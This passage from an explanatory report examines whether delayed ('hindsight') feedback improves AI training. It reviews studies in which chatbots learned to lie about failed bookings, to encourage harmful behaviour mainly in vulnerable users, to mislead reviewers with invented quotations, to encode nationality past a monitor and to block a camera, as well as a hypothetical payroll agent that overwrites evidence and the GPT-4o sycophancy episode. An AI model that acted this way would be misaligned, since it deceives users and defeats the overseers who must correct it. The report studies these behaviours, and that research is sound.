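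| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to disclose private data (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers to questions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, spotting false summaries (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The gains in privacy and TrustLLM's hallucination tasks are fairly large, while the changes in sycophancy are small. On HaluEval, hindsight feedback did little more than avoid the harm that immediate feedback caused. Surprisingly, though, 10,000 comparisons about shopping could make a model more or less willing to disclose someone's email address.

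### The test on 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with two of the finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B with DPO. Each person used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios, with ten people for each combination. They could ask about the price and the feature they needed, and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

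| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share choosing to return the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found no real difference, and might have released the worse one because it scored 0.05 points higher. Once buyers knew what they had bought, they rated the hindsight-trained chatbot more than a point higher than the other. Its immediate ratings were also positively correlated with true utility, while the other chatbot's had no significant relationship with it. Hindsight training therefore seems to have made immediate ratings more informative, presumably because customers were no longer judging false claims.

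These are people's judgments of finished chatbots, but the training data came from the language model, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on hindsight ratings from people. Liang and colleagues did check whether the simulated reviewer's choices resembled human ones. They asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios from the training set, and the model agreed with the majority every time. It also made the same purchasing decisions as the participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching all ten, and comparing the model with the majority leaves out the people who disagreed.

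The outcome was also unusually easy to judge. Within minutes, participants saw an on-screen statement about whether the product met the requirement. They hadn't spent their own money or tried to watch a film on the television. Those who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. The experiment tested the effect of correct information, which a fact-checker with the product table could have supplied before anyone bought anything. It doesn't show whether people can judge advice well after living with its consequences for weeks, when other things have happened too.

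### Training on users' approval

Two studies from 2024 had already trained models on imperfect feedback to see what they would learn. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round the chatbot held a batch of conversations, a second language model rated them as a user might, and the researchers selected the best-rated and worst-rated ones. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely. The algorithm suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need comparisons between two replies.

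Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. When users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it detected. When users were considering trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it mentioned the drawbacks less and less.

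In the remaining setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket. Its booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

Hindsight feedback would catch the false booking as soon as the traveller tried to check in. It would be less likely to catch the discouraging remark about the weather, because a traveller who stays home never finds out that the tool failed.

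The smoking case shows a different weakness. The simulated users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which raised their ratings of the chatbot later in the conversation. Their ratings were already a kind of hindsight feedback, since they had seen an outcome, but the harm would have come much later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it illustrates how a reviewer who sees only the first consequences can be as misleading as one who sees none.

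In the settings above, every user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. For the conversations about temptation, Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic population, in which only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot, which could see a short description of each user, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't call users gullible but distinguished the two groups in other ways.

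Such targeting is hard to detect by asking more users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there is about a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) that a random sample of 20 users includes none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the targeting either, because the chatbot's scores were the same after training with 2% vulnerable users as before.

### What an outside veto could do

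Anyone reading the conversation about drug use could see that it should not be rewarded just because the user approved of it. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They gave it a general instruction in one version and a list of principles in another. In a third version, it rated harm on a five-point scale. In a fourth, the researchers used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid.

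The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and none was reliable across the four settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the outside model to recognise. In the conversations about temptation and politics, the veto removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

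The second opinion came from a language model that judged immediately, without knowing how anything turned out, so the result is little evidence of what a human expert would catch a month later. It does suggest that adding a reviewer can change which kind of manipulation is rewarded, as well as how much of it there is. Mixing ordinary safety training into the data had a similar effect. Even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, while scores on safety tests improved.

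Williams and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but none of their experiments involved real users. The GPT-4o update offers some evidence from a real product. Lambert recounts that the updated model validated a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

### Reviewers with only a few minutes

The other 2024 study used human reviewers, but again only to judge the finished models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would make it harder for people to notice wrong answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its answer. Reviewers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes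 to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience.

They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies, and the other on human judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

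| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' own tests but failed harder ones. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results.

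Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions. The experiment therefore compares one hurried reviewer with several unhurried ones, and the hurried reviewer was wrong more often after the model was trained. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) was among the papers that took this result as evidence that ordinary RLHF can push a model into giving persuasive but wrong answers.

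However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on that interpretation in their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the passages in the reading task to 482 tokens during training. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The trained model therefore usually had no way of finding the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it wasn't given the passage at all. When the critics reran the original setup, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

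Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the added reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference in reward hacking.

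Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source. That situation is realistic, but if the model being trained also can't see the passage, it has no incentive to answer correctly. The original paper had also presented its setup as standard practice.

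The critics reran only one of the three experiments, but they found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't repeat the human study, so its measurements of human error still stand for the particular models that people reviewed. Those measurements are weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such models. Nobody in the corrected experiment had to wait for an outcome, because providing the passage, which was available from the start, was enough for training to improve accuracy.

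### The argument against rewarding outcomes

The shopping study and the corrected reading experiment both suggest that reviewers should get more information. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that one kind of information, the outcome of the AI's own actions, can make training more dangerous. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score through a series of actions, at least two of which are necessary.

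Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. At each step *i*, it looks for the action *a* that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where the sum contains all the rewards still to come. If a strange action on Monday leads to a high score on Friday, training makes that action more likely, and nobody has to understand why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves, known as Move 37, looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They could trust the result because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a score only approximates what people want, an equally baffling action may be brilliant, or it may be a way of cheating the score, and a reviewer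 may be unable to tell which.

Their alternative is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It replaces the sum of future rewards with a reviewer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward for the action, and the second is the reviewer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose usefulness the reviewer can see. A later success adds nothing to the score of an earlier action. In this report's terms, MONA trains on foresight feedback and deliberately excludes hindsight feedback.

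Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. The model was also rewarded for writing valid, correct tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured score went up while its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to begin as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to make much difference.

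The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. However, the researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its wording, which the monitor did not detect. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the rewrite described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite emphasised how little money was left. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

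The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long enough series of steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

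All three are small, artificial problems that the researchers designed to make cheating possible, and two of them have only two steps. They show that long-range optimisation can produce such cheating and that MONA can prevent it, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

Another experiment with the loan task bears directly on delayed review. This time the researchers based MONA's approval on an outcome. They gave the rewritten application to a separate, fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and rewarded the rewrite according to the result. The rewrites began to signal the applicant's nationality again. Although the model was no longer optimising its own future reward, rewarding it for the outcome still reinforced the hidden signal.

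Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the reviewer in advance. Referring to the work of Liang and colleagues, they argue that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy, a single-step problem, but risks encouraging multi-step reward hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep using forecasts and find other ways to help reviewers notice single-step deception.

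Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained with MONA would probably never find Move 37, because no reviewer would have approved of it beforehand. MONA's results also depend on the quality of the forecasts. In the box-pushing game, random errors in the approval scores forced the agent to optimise over more steps to perform well, which brought it closer to the range where it learned to cheat. The researchers intended MONA for AI whose strategies people could no longer follow. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred better monitoring.

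### The payroll agent under both methods

The payroll example can show which failures each method prevents. Suppose the agent can mislead people in two ways. It can claim to have checked the night-shift contracts when it couldn't find them. It can also overwrite the company's table of contractual rates to match the wrong payments. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| What the agent does | Manager's forecast on Monday | Review after payday |
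|---|---|---|
| Admits that it couldn't find the contracts | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Falsely claims to have checked them | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Leaves the table of rates alone | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Overwrites the table to match the wrong payments | 0.7 | 1.0 |

MONA would reward the false claim because the manager believes it and expects payday to go well, whereas hindsight feedback would penalise it because she later finds out about the six wrong payments.

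The methods' ranking reverses when the agent can overwrite the table of rates. The manager sees no reason for the agent to change the table and gives a slightly lower score for doing so, so MONA teaches the agent to leave it alone. After payday, the accountant compares the payments with the overwritten table, finds that they match, and gives full marks. Hindsight feedback therefore rewards the agent for overwriting the table and making wrong payments that match it. Neither step would succeed alone, because overwriting the table earns nothing by itself and the wrong payments would fail the accountant's check if the table were intact.

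Neither result is guaranteed. If the agent persuaded the manager that it was tidying up an outdated table, she might give it 0.9, and MONA would reward the first step of the fraud. Hindsight feedback would work if the review included someone with independent evidence, such as a night-shift worker who had kept her own copy of her contract. Liang and colleagues' simulated customer had similar protection, since the chatbot could talk about the product table but couldn't change it. An agent with access to a company's files can often change the evidence that a later reviewer will use. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for an AI that only gives advice than for one that acts, unless the developer keeps some of the evidence where the acting AI can't change it.

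### Combining later review with several reviewers

MONA excludes outcomes, but it allows feedback to be slow and to come from several reviewers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a prediction market, where people bet on how useful an action will be, or even from a whole research project. A panel of accountants could spend two weeks studying the agent's edit before scoring it, as long as nobody told them what happened on payday. This review would be delayed and multi-source, but still entirely foresight feedback. However, skilled forecasters might predict that a trick will succeed without pointing out that it is a trick. In the loan task, traders who noticed the coded nationality would expect a high score and bet accordingly.

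The researchers rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe: the reviewer's forecasts, forecasts from more powerful predictors, simulated outcomes, and real outcomes. Real outcomes come last because using them fully would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Simulated outcomes rank above them because the AI can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the box-pushing game to examine this range of options, which the original paper left as an open problem.

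A brief search found no training experiment that combines later review with several human reviewers, though recent work has tested some of these elements separately. *RELACE* (2026) uses hindsight without any human judgment. After an agent finishes a task, the method compares the probability the model assigns to each of the agent's actions before and after being shown the final result. It uses these comparisons for credit assignment.

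*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares sources of human feedback by training two models on critiques from each source and measuring their success rates on 184 website tasks. With critiques inferred from recordings of human interaction, the success rate rose from 78.8% to 84.8% for one model and from 83.7% to 90.8% for the other. With direct human feedback, the first model's rate instead fell to 75.5%, and the second's rose to 86.4%. These results hint that how people interact with an AI's work can be more informative than their comments on it, though the experiment doesn't involve later review by a group. The 2022 DeepMind study of recorded episodes did use delayed human judgments for training, but most of its episodes had only one rater.

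## Ratings of AI systems in real use

The shoppers who tested Liang and colleagues' chatbots learned within minutes whether they had bought the right product. In ordinary use, an outcome can take days or months to appear, and usually nobody asks the user to judge the system again when it does. The limited evidence comes from a small study that asked users for this later judgment, from the clicks and return visits that companies already record, and from software projects, which keep a dated history of every code change.

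### The same user, two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave eight people a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It uses a language model to sort conversations into nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework. When a conversation fits one of these topics, BITE asks the user to rate it on five-point scales. If she later opens an email in Gmail that seems related, BITE shows her the conversation again and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

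BITE captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | Average change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

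Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, and the average drop was less than half a point. It is the only quality with a *p*-value below the conventional .05. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work.

Even this result is fragile, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran five tests. Five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below .05 by luck, and a standard correction would require a value below .01.

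Judging by the clarity ratings, the tests probably used very few data points. All 29 clarity ratings that changed went down, which would be almost impossible by chance if they were independent, yet the *p*-value is .068. The test's usual approximation gives that value when only four pairs of values change, all downward. The researchers therefore probably compared one figure per participant, and perhaps only four people found the answers less clear the second time. Averaging by person is sensible, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it reduces 71 conversations to at most eight data points.

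Ratings can also fall because people rate inconsistently. Someone who starts near the top of a five-point scale has more room to move down than up, so ordinary variation from one rating to the next can look like a loss of trust.

The email that triggers the second rating is only a rough stand-in for an outcome. BITE requires it to be on the same topic as the conversation and to have a word overlap above 0.5, measured as

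$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of different words in the email and the conversation. This is a demanding threshold. If a booking confirmation has 100 different words and the chat about the trip had 300, the overlap cannot exceed 0.33, even if every word in the email also appeared in the chat. The rule favours emails about as long as the conversation, such as one that the chatbot helped to draft, over the short receipts that would show what the user did.

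Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and it is unclear what email would show whether the homework help was any good. An emailed grade might, but a routine message from the teacher might trigger the prompt too. The intervals were also surprisingly regular for a system that waits for email, with a median of 47.9 hours.

The interviews help explain why people changed their ratings. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after a colleague told her that the policy had been repealed. Another participant, a teaching assistant, discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. In both cases the new information already existed when the chatbot answered, so a careful check could have led to the revised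 rating on the first day.

A third participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, which made her more sceptical. Taking part in the study may therefore have caused some of the loss of trust. The study's firmest result is that the researchers obtained a second rating for only 39% of conversations, even with payments of up to $100 per person and automatic reminders.

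### Half a million thumbs

Companies have far more ratings, but normally only one per conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, to learn whether people approve of conversations that could undermine their judgment.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks. The first is that the user comes to believe something false, for example when Claude confirms that strangers are following her. The second is that she hands over a moral judgment, such as whether her partner is "toxic". The third is that she delegates an action that ought to express her own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it. More than 95% of the model's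 grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard because the analysis depends on the line between mild and moderate, which are only one level apart.

Sharma and colleagues also used the model to look for signs that a risk had become real, such as a user writing that she should have listened to her intuition. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

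| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher, for each of the three |
| Signs of actions or value judgments at odds with the user's own values, often with regret | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |

Anthropic's summary of the research describes the second row as a reversal of the first. But the two rows cover different conversations, mostly by different people, and nobody in the data rated the same advice before and after acting on it. The rows therefore don't show that users like such conversations at first and turn against them once they see the consequences. The users who regretted a message might have been less enthusiastic from the beginning.

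Part of the difference also comes from how the model sorted the conversations. It identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just told a chatbot they regret something will rarely give it a thumbs up. It identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The lower rows may also be based on few cases. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. At those rates, 500,000 conversations would include about 90 with signs of harmful actions and 240 with signs of adopted false beliefs. Rated conversations probably include more, because people tend to rate the ones that stand out.

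The result for potential harm is more reliable because it does not depend on what users wrote afterwards and it held across subject areas. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Flagged conversations also became more common during the year, so if users' ratings of Claude were rising generally, that rise would explain some of the difference.

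The false beliefs matter most for delayed review. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them. Some lost money or ran into legal trouble, yet most kept their beliefs. They had seen consequences of the advice, as hindsight feedback requires, but took them as further proof of those beliefs. If a company asked them to rate the advice again, they would probably give it another thumbs up, much as Bob would after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

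The participant with the repealed workplace policy changed her mind because a colleague corrected her. Someone whose false belief has driven away friends and relatives may have nobody left to correct them. In such cases, a second person's judgment is more useful than a second rating from the user, but who that person should be is a separate question.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude favoured harmful deference, as users' ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such deference, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of harmful answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew. The reward model, which was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, seems not to have the bias found in users'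 thumbs ratings, but selecting answers with it did not reduce harmful deference either. The researchers recommend training on long-term outcomes for users and having assistants check in with people periodically.

### The GPT-4o update and the search for a longer-term signal

OpenAI had already trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It combined this new signal with changes to the model's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The update did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release it because users approved of it in an A/B test, which compares the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users.

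The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began withdrawing the release, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, published days later, it acknowledged that it had overruled expert testers' unease and committed to a process in which such concerns could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

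Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the testers had not named sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it before the release. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault as well as sensing it, and the company had less excuse for preferring the users' judgment.

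Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version each day. This matters for the promised remedy because return visits are a delayed signal, measured after the conversation ends and without a survey, yet the result matched the thumbs ratings. People may return to a chatbot because its advice worked or because they enjoy the flattery, and visit counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

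Other evidence gives reason to doubt that frequent use means lasting benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but even then, heavy use would be poor evidence that the product helps.

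In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness in the real world, but it did not explain what those measures were. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The same post describes work with over 90 physicians on criteria for judging long conversations, which widens the range of reviewers but doesn't by itself add information about later outcomes. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

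Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would not fully solve this. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that developers who choose between versions by A/B test are optimising for retention whether they intend to or not. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and released the one that users liked and returned to. Picking the best of several models by a flawed score is much like using a flawed reward model to pick the best of several answers. It selects for the flawed score less strongly than training does, because there are only a few candidates, but it happens at every release.

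### What happens to code after the tests pass

Programmers have a record of later events that chatbot companies lack. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change to a project as a "pull request". The project's maintainers decide whether to accept it into the main code, or "merge" it, and the version-control system stores every later edit with its date and author.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, without knowing who or what had written each one. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a program marks by running tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes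 that passed included poor style, failure to solve the problem, and damage to other code.

That estimate already allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided the AI models' scores by this figure, so a model with 34% acceptance would count as reaching 50% of the human level. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that had changed since the merge, or the reviewers' inability to run the projects' usual automatic checks, but some must come from inconsistency between reviewers.

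The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, which human contributors do get. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The result shows that a program's assessment of finished work can differ from an expert's before anyone has used the work.

Maintainers' decisions have their own biases. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 659,501 pull requests by Tsay and colleagues, in which a contributor's earlier interactions with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites findings that projects merged most pull requests from the agent Claude Code, but nearly half of the merged ones only after human revision, and that a merge is weak evidence of code quality afterward. A merge is therefore still an early rating, which could in principle be corrected by what happens to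 the code later.

Several research teams have followed merged code from AI agents and from people to compare how well it survives, and their results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), compares studies by Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues with Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's own earlier *Will It Survive?* (2026).

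| Study | Time after merging | What it counted | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | Whether all the added lines were unchanged | Less likely to stay unchanged, for every agent |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Later pull requests that fixed the same file | More likely to need a fix |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Later edits to the most-changed file | Fewer edits for three agents, about the same for two |
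| Xia and Miller | Up to a year | Lines changed or deleted | Similar overall, but more changes to fix defects |
| *Will It Survive?* | At least 5 months | Lines changed or deleted | Changed later |

The last two studies report hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how likely an agent's line and a person's line are to be changed at any given moment, if neither has been changed yet. If the ratio *HR* stays constant, the shares of lines that survive unchanged are related by

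$$S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{HR}$$

*Will It Survive?* found a ratio of 0.83 when it compared code within the same projects and gave each pull request equal weight. Developers had changed 34.5% of the human lines by the end of 2025, so 65.5% survived. The formula then predicts that about 70% of agent lines would survive (0.655 to the power of 0.83), and 72% did. The two figures differ partly because the ratio was not constant.

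The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, practically no difference, and the gap appeared only later. This matters for deciding when to ask for a review, because a study that stopped after two weeks would have missed the gap.

Rahman and colleagues then analysed the same code, 854,139 lines from 215 projects, in 88 different ways. For agents that work under a developer's direction, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the advantage but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, the conclusion depended on the method. Of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, 15 showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code when each line was treated as independent evidence. Only three did once the researchers accounted for the fact that one edit often changes many lines of the same project, and randomly shuffling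 the labels produced just as many such results.

Working out why somebody changed a line is harder still. Many studies sort edits by keywords in the programmers' notes. In the team's earlier work, one version of the rules searched for "auth", as in authentication, to find edits that improved security. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their notes, which made preventive work on agent code look much more common than it was. In the newer study, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. The choice of sorting method may also affect Xia and Miller's finding about defects, because a similar result on Rahman and colleagues' data depended on the method used.

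Later edits don't reliably show whether the original code was good. Developers change good code when they add a feature to it, and they leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. Sawada and colleagues found that later edits to AI-written files mostly extended their features, while edits to human-written files mostly fixed bugs. Training that treated every later edit as a failure would penalise agents for writing code that others found worth building on. A person or a reliable program therefore has to judge each edit, which brings back the cost and disagreement of human review.

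### What observation can show without random assignment

None of these follow-up studies assigned later reviews at random. BITE asked again only when a suitable email arrived, Claude's users chose which conversations to rate, and developers chose which tasks to give to agents. An agent that gets the easy tasks will produce code that needs few changes, even if it is worse at programming than the human developers.

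Selection of this kind can distort ratings even when every reviewer reports correctly. Suppose that 100 managers ask an agent to edit their payroll files, and ten of the edits go wrong and leave staff underpaid. The managers of those staff get a related email 80% of the time, and the other managers get one 20% of the time. If each email triggers a second review, the company will receive late reviews of eight bad edits and 18 good ones. The failure rate in these reviews will be 31%, although the true rate is 10%. The company could correct for this if it knew the two percentages, but in practice it rarely would.

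An experiment could avoid the problem by randomly assigning the manager to one of two groups after each edit. Both groups would rate the work again a week later, one after seeing Friday's payments and the other after seeing only the agent's original report. A difference between the groups' second ratings would show the effect of seeing the outcome. Any change in ratings by the group that saw only the report would come from reflection, forgetting or inconsistency. BITE had no such comparison group, so its figures combine all of these effects.

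Random assignment would not have prevented the mistake made with the GPT-4o update, however. An A/B test normally assigns users at random, and this one seems to have correctly measured users' preference for the new version. The mistake was to treat that preference as a measure of whether the model was good for them. Researchers running a randomised trial of delayed ratings could make the same mistake if they measured success by return visits or by the approval of people who had come to believe something false.

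Observing real use can also reveal harms that are too rare to appear in small trials. If signs that a user has adopted false beliefs appear in 0.048% of conversations, the expected number in a trial of 200 conversations is about 0.1, and most such trials would include none. Researchers also could not ethically assign people to develop delusions and then ask them to rate the experience. For rare and serious harms, records of ordinary use are likely to remain the main evidence, and their first use is to identify which cases need a reviewer other than the user.

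## Psychology experiments on judging decisions after the fact

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments similar to that payroll experiment, but with decisions made by physicians and gamblers instead of AI agents. They give all participants the same account of a decision and vary only what participants learn about the result. Participants' judgments change even when the result reveals nothing about the quality of the decision, so hindsight feedback has its own biases.

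### The same decision with a good or a bad result

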